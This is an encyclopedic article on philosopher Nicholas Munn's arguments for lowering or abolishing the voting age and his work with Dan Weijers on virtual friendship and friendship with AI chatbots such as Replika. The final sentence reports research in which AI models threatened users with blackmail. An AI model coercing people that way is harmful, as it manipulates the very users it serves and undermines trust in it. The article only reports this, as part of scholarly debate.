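# Nicholas Munn, philosopher of friendship and technology at the University of Waikato

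## Education, university posts and work on votes for the young

Nicholas (Nick) Munn is a moral and political philosopher at the University of Waikato in Hamilton, New Zealand. Most of his published work concerns either the right to vote or the ethics of new technology. He argues that a minimum voting age wrongs the many young people who are already capable of voting. He has also argued that real friendships can form in virtual worlds, where people act together through characters. He and his colleague Dan Weijers have argued that people can be friends with an AI.

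### Degrees, posts and teaching

Munn took a law degree (LLB) and an honours degree in political science and philosophy at the University of Otago. His University of Waikato profile dates both to 2005. He then moved to Australia for a PhD at the University of Melbourne's Centre for Applied Philosophy and Public Ethics, awarded in 2010. In a biography for the Australasian Association of Philosophy, he writes that he worked at four universities in Melbourne (the University of Melbourne, Monash, RMIT and Deakin) before taking a permanent position at Waikato.

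Munn started at the University of Waikato as a lecturer in July 2012 and became a senior lecturer in February 2015, a rank he still held in May 2024. He is now associate professor of philosophy and associate dean academic of the Division of Arts, Law, Psychology and Social Sciences.

Munn names environmental ethics and political philosophy as his main teaching subjects. University of Waikato course records for February 2024 to June 2026 show that he taught human rights every year, environmental ethics in the summer sessions of 2025 and 2026, and philosophy of mind in 2025, along with legal research and writing and a course that prepares students for employment. His legal training also shows in his papers on voting, which rely on statutes and court judgments about as heavily as on other philosophers.

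Munn's regular co-author, Dan Weijers, joined Waikato's philosophy programme in 2016. Weijers specialises in wellbeing, particularly hedonism, the view that pleasure is what makes a life go well. Their first joint publication was a 2019 column defending the name "almond milk". By January 2026, Weijers's *Curriculum Vitae* listed 19 pieces written with Munn: three articles, four book chapters (one forthcoming), three papers in conference proceedings and nine columns or blog posts. Seven of the posts are from a 2021 series on pleasure and happiness that they wrote with Lorenzo Buscicchi. Of the ten academic pieces, seven are about friendship or companionship, online or with machines. None is about voting, on which Munn has mostly published alone.

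### The case against a voting age

Munn's own profile lists young people and democracy first among his interests. He is interested in enfranchisement, or giving people the right to vote, and a Queen Mary University of London profile of him describes the young as the largest group that democracies still leave out. In *Capacity testing the youth* (2012), he proposed testing whether people under the age of majority have the abilities that voting requires. The age limit would remain, but anyone below it who passed the test could vote. He gave a fuller account of the reasoning two years later.

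In *Capacity Testing as a Means for Increasing Political Inclusion*, Munn starts from the premise that every citizen capable of taking part in elections should have the vote. On this view, only incapacity or legitimate punishment for a crime can justify withholding it, so an age limit is defensible only as a proxy for incapacity. Munn finds that defenders of age limits do treat them as such a proxy. The political theorist Robert Dahl, for instance, dismissed the idea that an eight-year-old could be enlightened enough to help decide laws.

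Munn sets a low standard for the capacity to vote. A voter must understand the nature and effect of voting and be able to make a choice. He takes this standard from *Doe v. Rowe*, a 2001 case in which three people challenged a rule in Maine's constitution that barred anyone under guardianship for mental illness from voting. The court struck the rule down because it excluded people who understood what voting was.

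Munn defends this low standard by describing three adult voters. One studies the likely results of each outcome and votes accordingly, another votes as the leader of a religious congregation instructs, and a third finds every option dull and fills in the ballot at random. Democracies count all three votes equally, and hardly anyone proposes taking the vote away from the second and third voters. Munn argues that a state that requires so little of adults cannot require more of anyone else.

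Munn must also show that some people under 18 are capable of voting. He relies on Olive Stevens, who concluded in 1982 that nine-year-olds had the language to discuss politics and that eleven-year-olds had the vocabulary and framework to choose at a general election. That is an old study to rely on so heavily, although the philosopher David Archard still thought it the best available defence of children's capacity in 2004. But Munn needs to show only that some people under 18 are capable, and supporters of the present limit often grant that. They defend 18 as an approximation, accurate enough and easy enough to apply that its mistakes are tolerable. Munn considers each of those mistakes an injustice, because it denies a capable citizen a right for administrative convenience.

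Munn's second argument for lowering the voting age draws on the criminal law. In *Reconciling the Criminal and Participatory Responsibilities of the Youth* (2012), he observes that states hold children responsible for crimes years before they let them vote, although criminal responsibility demands more understanding than voting does. England sets the age of criminal responsibility at ten. Lowering the voting age is one way to remove the mismatch. Munn also suggests modelling criminal responsibility on *doli incapax*, the Australian doctrine under which courts presume that a young child cannot form criminal intent unless the prosecution proves otherwise. Because a state could remove the mismatch by treating young offenders more leniently, the case for lowering the voting age still depends on the earlier argument about capacity.

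### Are children competent enough?

Critics mostly reply that voting requires more knowledge and experience than Munn allows. Wall (2022) reports several versions of this objection in *Exploring Children's Suffrage*, a collection that includes a chapter by Munn. Matthew Clayton holds that democracies need voters who understand the political system and the social and economic issues under debate. Philip Cowley and David Denver point out that even adolescents have little experience beyond family and school, and remember only two or three years of government.

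In *The Trap of Incrementalism in the Political Inclusion of Children*, Munn argues that anyone who would deny children the vote because they lack experience or are easy to manipulate should say whether inexperienced and gullible adults must lose it too. If those adults can keep the vote, he argues, children are being excluded because of their age and the stated reason is an excuse.

That reply is a serious challenge to people who want every adult to keep the vote, but less so to Jason Brennan, an American philosopher who defends epistocracy, a system that gives political power to the knowledgeable. Brennan thinks many adults are incompetent to vote and is willing to disenfranchise some of them, because he thinks nobody should have to live under the decisions of an incompetent electorate. In a draft response, *Against Democracy Epistocracy*, Munn objects that Brennan never specifies how much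 competence a voter needs, while democracies already have a standard that most adults meet easily. He adds that epistocracy would repeat the wrong it is meant to correct, since the people it excluded would have to obey a government they had no part in choosing.

The second objection is a good one, but the first is incomplete because it shows which standard democracies apply to adults without showing that the standard is high enough. Someone who already thinks the legal standard for adults is too low will not be persuaded by learning that many twelve-year-olds could meet it. Munn's case is strongest as a conditional claim that if democracies require only this much of adults, they should not require more of the young.

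*Disenfranchisement and the Capacity/Equality Puzzle* (2020) argues on liberal egalitarian grounds that states are morally required to withhold the vote from children while letting every adult vote, including adults with cognitive disabilities. If the argument succeeds, a state can treat a child and an adult of similar ability differently without inconsistency, and Munn is wrong to insist on one standard for everybody.

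### A test that can only add voters

Munn's remedy in these early papers was to keep an age limit but lower it, perhaps to fourteen, though he thought sixteen more politically feasible. Everyone above the limit would get the vote automatically, as now. Anyone below it could ask to take a capacity test, as could adults whom the law excludes because of cognitive disability, and the state would have to enrol anyone who passed. The test would be voluntary, and nobody could lose an existing vote by failing it. It would be pass or fail, so an exceptionally capable fifteen-year-old and a barely capable one would get equal votes.

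Paul Appelbaum and colleagues had turned the *Doe* standard into an interview for people with Alzheimer's disease, and Munn borrows three of its questions. The first is what the people of the state will do today to pick the next governor. Saying that they will go to the polls and vote scores two points, a partly right answer such as a remark about election day scores one, and saying that television presenters decide the result scores none. The second is how the winner will be decided. In the third, the person chooses between two positions described in the question. A person needs four of the six points to pass.

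This pass mark is looser than the legal standard behind it. A person could score full marks on two questions and nothing on the third, and so pass without showing any ability to choose, which is essential under *Doe*. The studies Munn cites tested the questions on people with Alzheimer's disease and serious mental illness, and he offers no trial with children. He applies the test to children because he holds that capacity means the same thing in every citizen. He may be right, but a pilot in a few schools would be cheap and would provide a good deal more evidence.

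The history of voting tests is a harder problem. American states used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting, often with "grandfather clauses" that spared white voters by exempting men whose forebears had been entitled to vote. Munn accepts that any test designed to exclude is illegitimate, and that literacy had little to do with political capacity. He argues that his own test is different because it cannot take the vote from anyone who has it, and a young person who fails will still get the vote at the age limit. Corrupting the test would therefore gain very little, since the people wrongly passed could vote in only a few elections before reaching that age.

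Munn takes one form of the worry more seriously, which is that wealthy or religious schools might coach their pupils to pass and so add voters who think as they do. He replies that if a coached child really understands voting, it does not matter how she learned, and that the state could require schools to offer classes to anyone who wants them. In practice this protects adults better than children, because a biased examiner could still decide which thirteen-year-olds vote early.

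Munn's design avoids most of the other difficulties Archard had raised. The cost is manageable because schools already run standardised tests and people who pass never have to sit the test again. The design limits cultural bias because the test covers how elections work, not how voters reason, so someone who votes as a community leader directs can still pass. Young people who fail are not permanently excluded, since they will all eventually reach the age limit. An adult with a cognitive disability who fails could be, because the law that already excluded them would still apply.

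### From capacity tests to votes for everyone

Munn's support for the test later weakened. In *Against the Political Exclusion of the Incapable* (2018), he argued that excluding incapable people from voting prevents no significant harm and brings no significant benefit, so states should heavily modify the capacity standard and perhaps abandon it. By the time of the paper on incrementalism, he leaned towards letting all citizens start voting whenever they wish, without compelling them to vote. Officials would discard the ballots of people who could not fill them in, as they already do.

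Munn, in *[n] infants, [n] votes*, a set of lecture slides, argues for enfranchising everyone from birth. He doubts that any infant is capable of voting, but a state that enfranchises everyone can be sure that it never excludes a capable child. He thinks including an incapable person is a much less serious mistake than excluding a capable one, because only the exclusion breaches a right. Most infants would fail to cast a valid vote, and the rest would choose at random, so their votes would spread evenly across the options. He suggests that if an election must contain some random votes, we should want as many as possible so that they cancel out.

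That last suggestion is a mistake. When people vote at random between two candidates, the lead that one gets by luck is typically around the square root of the number of voters, or about 100 votes for 10,000 voters and 1,000 for a million. Adding random voters therefore increases the lead in votes, which decides the election, even though the lead becomes a smaller share of the total. The effect would still be tiny except in a very close race, so Munn's broader claim that the risk is small still holds. It is less clear that young children would vote at random, since many would presumably vote as a parent told them to. Munn replies to the worry about clustered votes that nobody objects when adults' votes cluster, but his reply is about competent voters, and a four-year-old following instructions is a different case.

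Munn is more cautious in *Political Inclusion as a Means of Generating Justice for Children*, where he keeps capacity as the condition for casting one's own ballot but proposes that a parent or caregiver cast a proxy vote for children who lack it. The paper is mainly about what children would gain. He cites UNICEF figures from 2017 that put 19.5 per cent of the world's children in extreme poverty, against 9.2 per cent of adults, and notes that social spending on the elderly in the European Union was roughly three times spending on the young between 1990 and 2003. He argues that governments look after people who can vote them out, which children cannot do.

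The figures show that children are worse off, but not that lacking the vote is the reason. To argue that it is, Munn points to women and minorities, whose position improved after they won the vote. The legal scholar Rosalind Dixon and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum reject the comparison with women, arguing that the law wrongly treated women as immature, whereas children really are immature. Munn replies that some children are not, so the dispute again depends on the evidence about competence.

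### The campaign for votes at 16

Campaigners in New Zealand and elsewhere want a voting age of 16. Munn supports them but thinks their target is too modest. In his paper on incrementalism, he argues that if philosophers publicly defended votes at 12, or from birth, 16 would start to look like the compromise. Tak Wing Chan and Matthew Clayton had warned that the reasoning behind votes at 16 would, if repeated, lead to votes for six-year-olds, which they called absurd. Munn denies that this would be absurd. We can only guess whether his tactic would make 16 more attractive to voters or alarm them about where the argument leads.

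The best evidence for a voting age of 16 comes from Austria, which lowered its national voting age in 2007. Studies there found that 16- and 17-year-olds chose as competently as older voters and turned out at higher rates than older first-time voters. Munn acknowledges that there was no comparable evidence for anyone younger. *Lowering the Voting Age*, an article on the New Zealand debate, criticises the usual arguments for failing to show why the limit should be 16 and not 18, and says the real question is when young people become competent. Munn could agree with nearly all of this, since he also sees nothing special about 16.

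In his journalism, Munn makes the more modest case for lowering the voting age to 16. When New Zealand's 2020 general election was moved from 19 September to 17 October, people who turned 18 in between gained a vote. In *Lowering New Zealand's voting age to 16*, a column for The Conversation, Munn remarks that those four weeks could hardly be the difference between a reasoned choice and a random one. In a later column, *Parliament now has to justify keeping the voting age at 18*, he adds that most 16-year-olds still live with family and attend school, where others can encourage them to vote, and that people who vote once tend to vote again. In 2022 the Supreme Court declared the limit of 18 inconsistent with the Bill of Rights. The voting age is still 18 because the declaration, as The Spinoff explained in *The Supreme Court's judgment on the voting age and what comes next*, did not change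 the law or oblige Parliament to change it.

### Aristotle's friendships and companion chatbots

In his work on technology, Munn asks what friendship requires, and much of the philosophy on that question goes back to Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that friends wish each other well and know that they do. He distinguishes three kinds of friendship by what each friend values in the other. In a friendship of use, such as one between business partners, each values the benefits the other brings. In a friendship of pleasure, each enjoys the other's company. Both kinds tend to end when the benefit or the enjoyment does.

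Virtue friendship is the highest kind. Each friend values the other's good character and wishes the other well for the other's own sake. Such friends are also useful and pleasant to each other, but the friendship does not depend on this, so it lasts as long as they stay good. Aristotle thought it rare because few people are good enough and because friends need time and a shared life to know and trust each other. A sceptic about friendship online or with a machine may therefore mean that it is not friendship at all, or only that it falls short of this ideal.

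A companion chatbot is an AI program designed to act as a friend or partner. Replika, the example Munn and Weijers use most, is an app that the American company Luka released in 2017. Users name their Replika, choose its appearance and talk with it by text or voice. The program stores details from earlier conversations and uses them in later ones, which gives the exchanges some of the continuity of a human relationship. Some users treat their Replika as a romantic partner. Paying subscribers get more features. The software runs on Luka's servers, so the company can change or shut down a user's companion without the user's agreement.

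## Friendship in online games and at a distance

### The case against friendship by text

When Munn began writing about friendship, many philosophers doubted that people could become close friends online. In *Unreal Friends?* (2000), Cocking and Matthews had called it "simply psychologically impossible" to establish a close friendship in a purely virtual setting. They worked at the Charles Sturt University branch of the centre where Munn later took his PhD.

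Cocking and Matthews start from what friends notice about each other without being told. A man who fits three deadlocks to his front door may think he is only being prudent, but a friend who watches him fuss over the locks can see that he is anxious. Friends act on what they notice by teasing him, reassuring him or getting him out of the room when his ex-partner arrives, and over time he changes in response. Cocking and Matthews hold that any plausible theory of friendship must include this process of mutual interpretation.

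Text removes most of the cues friends would interpret. A person writing an email chooses what to mention, takes as long as he likes to reply and can ignore a question. Even if he has no wish to deceive, he presents an edited version of himself. Cocking and Matthews set liars aside to show that sincere people face the same obstacle.

They also consider two correspondents who try to overcome this problem by carefully reporting their own faults and reactions. They argue that this would fail because people cannot report traits they are unaware of. Reporting would also spoil much of what it described, since rolling your eyes at a friend's sarcasm stops being playful once you write it out.

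This is a good account of what email lacks, but it gives more support to the claim that email makes friendship harder than to the claim that email makes it impossible. People reveal more in writing than they intend. Felix and Bülow, in *On Friendship Between Online Equals*, point to slips, habits of phrasing and the hours when someone writes. Cocking and Matthews also limited their claim to email and chat rooms, and left open whether friendships could form over video.

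### Shared activity in virtual worlds

In a 2012 article on immersive virtual worlds, Munn agreed that friendships do not begin by email or chat, but for a different reason. He thinks friendships form largely through shared activity, which most online communication does not offer. In newsgroups, chat rooms, email and instant messaging, people do little or nothing besides communicate.

Online role-playing games differ from email, chat and social networks such as Facebook because the players are there to do something together and talk while they do it. Munn argues that this makes playing such a game relevantly similar to doing things together in the physical world. If shared activity allows friendships to form in the physical world, it can do the same in a game. Email, chat and social networks can only sustain friendships that began in the physical world or in a game.

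Suppose five strangers in World of Warcraft set out to kill a monster that none of them could defeat alone. One keeps the monster's attention, another heals the group and the other three attack. If the healer stops concentrating, all five probably die and have to start again. After a few evenings, each of them knows who stays calm, who blames the healer and who gives up treasure to a player who needs it more. Many players belong to a guild, a standing group that may play together every week for years.

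The example also partly answers Cocking and Matthews, because members of the group could learn who was patient without anyone having to say so. Felix and Bülow make this point about games in general, where players reveal their characters by how they cooperate and how they take defeat. Games don't reveal everything about a player, and they reveal temper much sooner than some other things.

Munn's case for games is stronger than his case against text. Conversation can itself be a shared activity, and Aristotle listed doing philosophy together, which is mostly talk, alongside hunting and playing dice as ways friends spend their days. The earliest online role-playing worlds were also entirely text, and players acted together in them by reading descriptions and typing commands. Munn needs to distinguish doing something together from merely exchanging news, and people can do either in writing.

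### What studies of online friends have found

Munn cites Cole and Griffiths's *Social interactions in massively multiplayer online role-playing gamers* (2007), which reports a survey of 912 players from 45 countries. High percentages said they had made lifelong friends or partners through the games. The players had volunteered, so the survey cannot show how common such friendships are among players generally. But it is evidence against the claim that they are impossible, unless a great many players are wrong about who their friends are.

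The survey does not show that shared activity produced the friendships. In *Virtually Friends*, Foucault Welles, Rousse and colleagues (2014) examined this question more directly in Second Life, a virtual world where people socialise, build things and attend events. They conducted 65 semi-structured interviews with residents in its busiest areas, asking whom they counted as friends and what they expected of them. Friendships were common but did not necessarily depend on shared activities or on being in the same virtual place. Frequent text messages did more to start and maintain friendships.

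That is a problem for Munn's view, because it suggests that friendships in a virtual world can form through the kind of communication he thought inadequate. The evidence is not decisive. Second Life gives its residents no common task, so shared activity may matter more in a game where players fail unless they cooperate. Interviews are also a weak way to find out what caused a friendship, since people may remember the conversations better than what they were doing at the time. But the study does not support the idea that text can only maintain friendships.

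*I'm Petting the Laptop, Which Has You Inside It* (2025) provides more recent evidence for the same conclusion. It reports interviews with 25 people who had formed close friendships and kept them up for years entirely online, on a wide range of platforms. Because everyone interviewed already had such a friendship, the study cannot show how often people succeed in forming one, but even a few real cases are enough to refute the claim that such friendships are impossible.

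An online friendship could be real and still do less for a person's happiness than a face-to-face one, and the evidence on this is mixed. In a 2006 survey of 30,000 users of virtual worlds by the researcher Nick Yee, about 30 per cent said they had told virtual friends secrets or personal problems that they had never told their offline friends. But virtual worlds offer only sight and sound, which rules out many of the pleasures that friends share. James Fowler and Nicholas Christakis, who followed a large social network for 20 years, concluded that happiness spreads only between people who are physically close. This evidence is relevant to Munn's later, stronger claim, but it does not affect his 2012 claim that friendships can form in games.

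### Pen pals, surprise parties and house-sitters

Munn returned to the subject in 2021 in a short conference paper with Weijers, *Good friendships improve our lives. But can virtual friendships be good?* Covid lockdowns had given the question practical importance. Munn and Weijers suggest that if virtual friendships are about as valuable as others, a longer lockdown with good communication technology might be better than a shorter one with more infections. They argue that friendship requires neither physical presence nor complete honesty.

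Munn and Weijers use the example of pen pals to argue that friends need not be physically present. Long before the internet, people wrote regularly to others in distant countries whom they never met, and it is reasonable to believe that some of them were good friends. Munn and Weijers accept that touch matters for wellbeing, and cite a study of 53 mothers and infants in which a mother's touch reduced her baby's stress response. But touch can be good for people without being part of what friendship is.

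The argument about honesty is a reply to Fröding and Peterson's *Why virtual friendship is no genuine friendship*. They hold that only friendships with substantial real-life interaction are genuine. They base this on virtue friendship, which they take to require admiring the whole friend, not just a part. Online friends can choose when and how they appear, so each may miss much of the other without realising it.

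Fröding and Peterson imagine Alice and Betty, who meet online and get on at once. Betty is never available on Wednesday or Friday afternoons. One Wednesday Alice goes swimming and sees her in the pool with a physiotherapist, recovering from a traffic accident that Betty had never mentioned. Alice had formed her opinion of Betty without knowing something important about her.

Munn and Weijers reply that this standard demands complete honesty between two fully virtuous people, and that hardly any friendships meet it, online or off. They are right, but Aristotle thought such friendships rare, so Fröding and Peterson could accept the point. They could still say that concealment is easier online and that this makes online friendships worse. Munn and Weijers therefore need to show that concealment does not always matter.

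Munn and Weijers distinguish kind lies from malicious ones. If a friend lies to keep your surprise party secret, you will not hold it against her. If she promises to look after your house while secretly planning a wild party there, you will probably stop being friends. They conclude that we do not need to know everything about our friends as long as they have positive intentions towards us. Their first version of the inclusive account therefore defines friendship by positive intentions and a clear majority of positive interactions.

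By that test Alice and Betty can be friends, because Betty hid her injury out of embarrassment and meant no harm. Felix and Bülow go further and argue that the concealment helped, because it let Alice judge Betty's character without prejudice about disability, so two people who might never have met as equals offline could do so online. That is plausible, but Alice also lost the chance to help a friend through a bad time, the kind of loss that worried Cocking and Matthews. The 2021 paper does not discuss their argument or explain how someone online can tell whether a friend's intentions are good, which is harder when a malicious liar can hide more.

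Munn and Weijers conclude that virtual friendships are not inferior, so it would not matter if they took time away from friendships in person. This goes further than their argument supports. The example of the pen pals shows that people can be friends without touch, but it does not show that they lose nothing without it. Munn and Weijers themselves say that some kinds of touch may be a basic human need, and a person whose friends all live in other countries may not have that need met.

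### Do online friendships reduce prejudice?

Munn and Weijers also claim that online friendships have an advantage over in-person ones because they bring together people who would not otherwise meet. A 15-year-old has few chances to talk to adults outside her family as an equal, since even teachers have authority over her. In a World of Warcraft guild, the other players may not know her age. Online friends can also come from unfamiliar cultures and religions, and Munn and Weijers predict that prejudice will decline as such friendships become common.

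They support this with two research reviews, one on friendships between members of different groups and the other on indirect contact between groups. Both provide evidence that such contact reduces prejudice. But Munn and Weijers offer no data showing that people who make friends online end up with a more varied set of friends, and the internet makes it easy to find people much like oneself.

The two advantages they describe are also in tension. A guild in which nobody knows anyone's age or background may treat its members more equally, but a player who never learns that her friend is Muslim has little reason to change how she thinks about Muslims. The prediction may be correct for friends who talk about their lives, but it is still a hypothesis, which researchers could test by surveying players before and after they join a guild.

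### A change of mind about text

The pen-pal example contradicts Munn's 2012 argument that communication alone could sustain a friendship but not begin one, because strangers who write letters are only communicating. If pen pals can become good friends, people who meet by email or in a chat room can too. The 2021 paper does not acknowledge the change and cites the 2012 article only for the example of teenagers and adults playing in a guild.

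It is simpler to say that Munn changed his mind between the two papers than to reconcile them. He could count a long correspondence as a shared activity, but then a long exchange of emails would count as well, and his contrast between games and earlier forms of online communication would largely disappear. The later view is better because it fits the interviews from Second Life and does not require explaining away friendships that people have conducted by post.

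Others have since defended friendship by text in more detail. Kristjánsson (2021), in *Online Aristotelian Character Friendship as an Augmented Form of Penpalship*, argues that even virtue friendship can begin and develop through sustained, serious email. His model is the correspondence between Voltaire and Catherine the Great, who never met. His claim is bolder than Munn and Weijers's, because he thinks online friends can meet Aristotle's standard, which Munn and Weijers reject.

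### Who controls a virtual world

If people can have real friendships in a virtual world, they have a lot to lose when it closes. In *The real ethical problem with metaverses*, Munn and Weijers (2023) apply this idea to metaverses, which are virtual worlds meant for work, socialising and almost anything else people do online.

Many philosophers object that such places are unreal, often citing Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its user a very pleasant but simulated life. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in because we want to do things, not merely seem to do them. Munn and Weijers answer with surveys in which people are told they are already in a machine and may leave. By their account, most people prefer to stay if they can forget that their life is virtual.

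Those surveys may show little more than that people prefer the life they already have. Munn and Weijers have a better reply: a metaverse contains other people, while Nozick's machine offers only the illusion of company. Users of a metaverse can keep their existing friends, make new ones and work together on projects, as hundreds of Minecraft players already do when they rebuild the settings of *Star Wars* or *Harry Potter*.

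Munn and Weijers think the real problem is ownership. They worry about a metaverse that keeps a lasting record of what its users do, is as widely used as the largest social networks and belongs to one company with no serious competitor. Users who disliked how the company ran it could not take their friends, identities and creations elsewhere, and the company could close it whenever it stopped making money. They acknowledge that no such metaverse existed in 2023, when the virtual-reality platform VRChat had only tens of thousands of simultaneous users.

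Munn and Weijers propose treating a dominant metaverse as a public utility, like the electricity supply, with a government guarantee that it would continue if its owner tried to shut it down. Regulators could also make companies give fair notice of a closure, pay compensation or help users move their data. Munn and Weijers consider full public ownership but worry about cost and censorship, and end up favouring cooperation between companies, governments and civil society. They do not settle who would pay to run a world that its owner had abandoned.

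Friends who lose a virtual world can still write to each other if they have exchanged addresses, and even on Munn's 2012 view that would be enough to sustain the friendship. But Munn and Weijers imagine a user who looks for her best friend after a metaverse closes and cannot find him, because he was an AI that existed only there.

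## Whether an AI can be a friend

### The argument from feeling

Most philosophical accounts of friendship imply that this user has not lost a friend, because the AI never felt anything for her. Weijers and Munn (2022), in *Human-AI friendship*, set out the reasoning in three steps:

1. Friendship requires appropriate feelings, such as love for a friend or joy at her successes.
2. An AI cannot have those feelings.
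3. Therefore an AI cannot be a friend.

They call the first premise the appropriate sentimentality criterion. Bennett Helm, whose encyclopedia article surveys the philosophy of friendship, finds "widespread agreement" on it. Fröding and Peterson, who also reject purely virtual friendships, apply it to AI. They argue that an AI can only mimic admiration, so a person can have at most an "as-if friendship" with one.

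The second premise may mean only that today's AI lacks the feelings, or that no AI could ever have them. Alexis Elder, a philosopher who writes about social robots, accepts only the weaker claim. She thinks that existing robots are too simple to value anyone, but that an android like Data in *Star Trek* could be a real friend.

John Danaher disputes the second premise. In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), he argues that robots can plausibly be virtue friends. In an earlier essay for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, he gives two reasons. Robots may one day develop inner lives, or it may be enough for them to behave as a friend would, since we can judge human friends only by their behaviour too. Ryland (2021), in *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It*, thinks the appeal to behaviour sets too low a standard. The Alexa assistant on her phone will talk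 about dinosaurs for as long as she likes without sounding bored, but this is little evidence that it is interested in dinosaurs or is her friend.

Weijers and Munn think Danaher may be right that AI will eventually have feelings, but they expect many people never to believe it. They instead deny the first premise, that friendship requires feelings. If they are right, it doesn't matter whether AI ever has feelings, so their reply works against the argument with either version of the second premise.

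### Shelly, Sam and Spot

Weijers and Munn begin with Shelly and Sam, who wish their friend Charlie equally well. Shelly is very emotional and Sam is not. When Charlie succeeds, Shelly feels more joy, although Sam may want the success just as much but be too depressed to feel joy. When someone Charlie loves dies, Shelly may be so distraught that she needs care herself, while Sam turns up and helps.

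Weijers and Munn conclude that feeling is only a sign of what matters. They think we value caring feelings because these usually lead to caring intentions, which usually lead to caring behaviour. But Sam does feel something, so a defender of the criterion can agree that more feeling does not make a better friend and still insist that some feeling is necessary. Weijers and Munn therefore need cases in which there is no feeling at all.

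One counterexample is depersonalisation disorder, which makes people feel detached from reality and often leaves them unable to feel love. A person who had recovered from it told the BBC that people with the disorder know they love their family, but only "academically". The criterion implies that they cannot be friends to anyone, which Weijers and Munn reasonably reject. But the same person said that relationships "lose their essential quality", which suggests that the loss of feeling matters even if a friendship can survive it.

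The other case is an alien called Spot, who has beliefs and desires but none of the feelings we associate with friendship. You and Spot enjoy each other's company, want the best for each other and make sacrifices for each other. You ask Spot to stand beside you at an important ceremony, and your human friend Hamish objects that Spot cannot be a real friend. But Hamish, who has all the right feelings, has often let you down, and Spot never has. Weijers and Munn say you should give up the criterion and let Spot stand beside you. They also mention Spock, who asks a friend to stand by him at his wedding in *Star Trek*. Spock is a poor example of a friend without feelings, because later in the episode he beams with joy when he finds that friend alive.

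The example of Spot is a good argument that friendship does not require emotion, but it does not show that friendship is possible without consciousness. A person with depersonalisation disorder is conscious, and most readers will imagine Spot as conscious too, an alien who notices that you are in trouble and understands why it matters. Replika may not be conscious, so Weijers and Munn need a further argument to show that a chatbot can be a friend.

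### Two conditions for friendship

On their inclusive account, a relationship is a friendship if it meets two conditions, and only then. Each party must have positive intentions towards the other, and their dealings with each other must include what Weijers and Munn call a "preponderance" of rewarding ones. Having a positive intention towards someone means wanting good things for them and thinking those things worth bringing about. A preponderance means that, for each party, the rewarding interactions clearly outweigh the bad and neutral ones. Once a relationship meets both conditions, better intentions and a greater number of rewarding interactions make the friendship stronger.

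Suppose a con artist and the woman he plans to rob enjoy each other's company for months. They are not friends, even if he feels sorry for her, because he cares too little about her welfare to give up the robbery. Two colleagues who wish all of humanity well but find each other dull, because one loves *Star Wars* and the other *Star Trek*, are not friends either. They have the good intentions but not the rewarding interactions. You and Spot have both the good intentions and the rewarding interactions.

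The account is harder to defend when people meet both conditions but still do not seem to be friends. Prvulovich's Oxford prize-winning essay, *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?* (2025), gives the example of a caring nurse or teacher. A patient may wish his nurse well in return and enjoy her visits without the two being friends. Weijers and Munn could call this a weak friendship, since they allow for degrees of friendship. But a devoted nurse who sees a patient every day for months would meet both conditions to a high degree, perhaps higher than a friend the patient sees twice a year.

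Prvulovich suggests that the missing element is a friend valuing us in particular. The two dull colleagues meet the first condition merely by wishing everybody well. Adding such a requirement would improve the definition but make it harder for chatbots to meet. A Replika attends to only one user, but it would have attended in the same way to anyone who had downloaded it.

### How a chatbot could meet them

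Some people talk to their Replika chatbot nearly every day for years. Weijers and Munn read comments from many such users in Facebook groups. Some regularly ask how their "Rep" is feeling and try to support it. Others delight in helping it discover new things, as a parent might. These users seem to wish their chatbots well. Because they could stop at any time, Weijers and Munn infer that they find the conversations rewarding. That is usually a fair inference, but people can also keep returning to something out of compulsion, as some gamblers do with slot machines.

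Weijers and Munn use "intention" and "reward" in the functional sense for the chatbot's half of each condition. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind identify a mental state by what it does. On this view, a desire for your happiness is whatever steers behaviour towards your happiness, whether it is in a brain or a computer. Weijers and Munn imagine a parenting droid, a robot programmed to help a child grow up healthy. They argue that because the droid works towards what is good for the child, rather than simply obeying, it wants good things for the child even if it feels no love. They say that Replika is also programmed to benefit its users.

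They treat rewards similarly. People learn from pleasure what to do again, and Replika learns what to say from users' ratings of individual messages. Years of good ratings would therefore count as a preponderance of rewarding interactions for the chatbot. In *Captive friends*, a talk from December 2025, Weijers still defines friendship by the same two conditions, with rewards and intentions "understood functionally".

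This reading makes the conditions very easy for a machine to meet. A spam filter has the goal of protecting its user from junk mail, and it improves when she corrects it. It would apparently satisfy the machine's half of both conditions, so the two would fail to be friends only because she is indifferent to it. Most functionalists require more, because they identify a desire by its connections with many other states, including beliefs and plans. A chatbot that remembered a user's troubles, worked out how to help and tried something else when that failed would be a much better candidate for wanting her to be well. Weijers and Munn do not say how much of this is necessary.

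Others deny that a chatbot has intentions. Klingsheim (2025), in *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship*, the runner-up for the same Oxford prize, writes that an AI's caring behaviour reflects "code, not care". In one of Klingsheim's examples, Ala acts like a friend to Pia only because Pia is popular. The example is a good objection to Danaher's reliance on behaviour, but not to the inclusive account, which would also disqualify Ala because she lacks a positive intention.

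Klingsheim also argues that friendly behaviour is good evidence of friendly attitudes in people, because we know people can have them, but not in AI, because we know it cannot. Prvulovich compares the chatbot to an actor, whose tears do not persuade us because we know he is acting. Both arguments work only if we already know that AI lacks these attitudes. A functionalist will reply that the right kind of code would be care. The disagreement is about the nature of mind, so neither side settles it by describing friendship.

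### Programming, inequality and the sense that it is real

Munn and Weijers (2025) extend their defence in *Human–AI friendship is possible and can be good*. They propose a "flexible conception of friendship" and answer four objections: that people cannot see AI as their friends, that the friendships are bad because they are unequal, that AI lacks the capacity for friendship, and that it displaces more valuable human friends. In earlier papers, they replied to the first three and to the worry that an AI is friendly only because someone programmed it to be.

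Programming an AI to be your friend looks like ordering a person to be your friend when they cannot disobey, and a person under such an order would not really wish you well. Weijers and Munn reply that genes and upbringing program people too, since nobody chooses to prefer smiles to scowls. They are right that a preference can be your own even though something outside you caused it. But a company that programs a companion chatbot profits from the friendship, whereas evolution had nothing to gain from your choice of friends.

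In *Can we be friends with AI?*, Munn and Weijers (2023) go further and call programming an advantage. They argue that we could be certain of an AI's good intentions if it had been programmed to have them, while we can never be certain of a human friend's. That would be true only if developers could write good intentions directly into a program, but they mostly train modern chatbots on examples and feedback, with results that can surprise them. *With Friends Like These* (Lott and Hasselberger, 2025) cites research by the AI company Anthropic on models that threatened users with blackmail.

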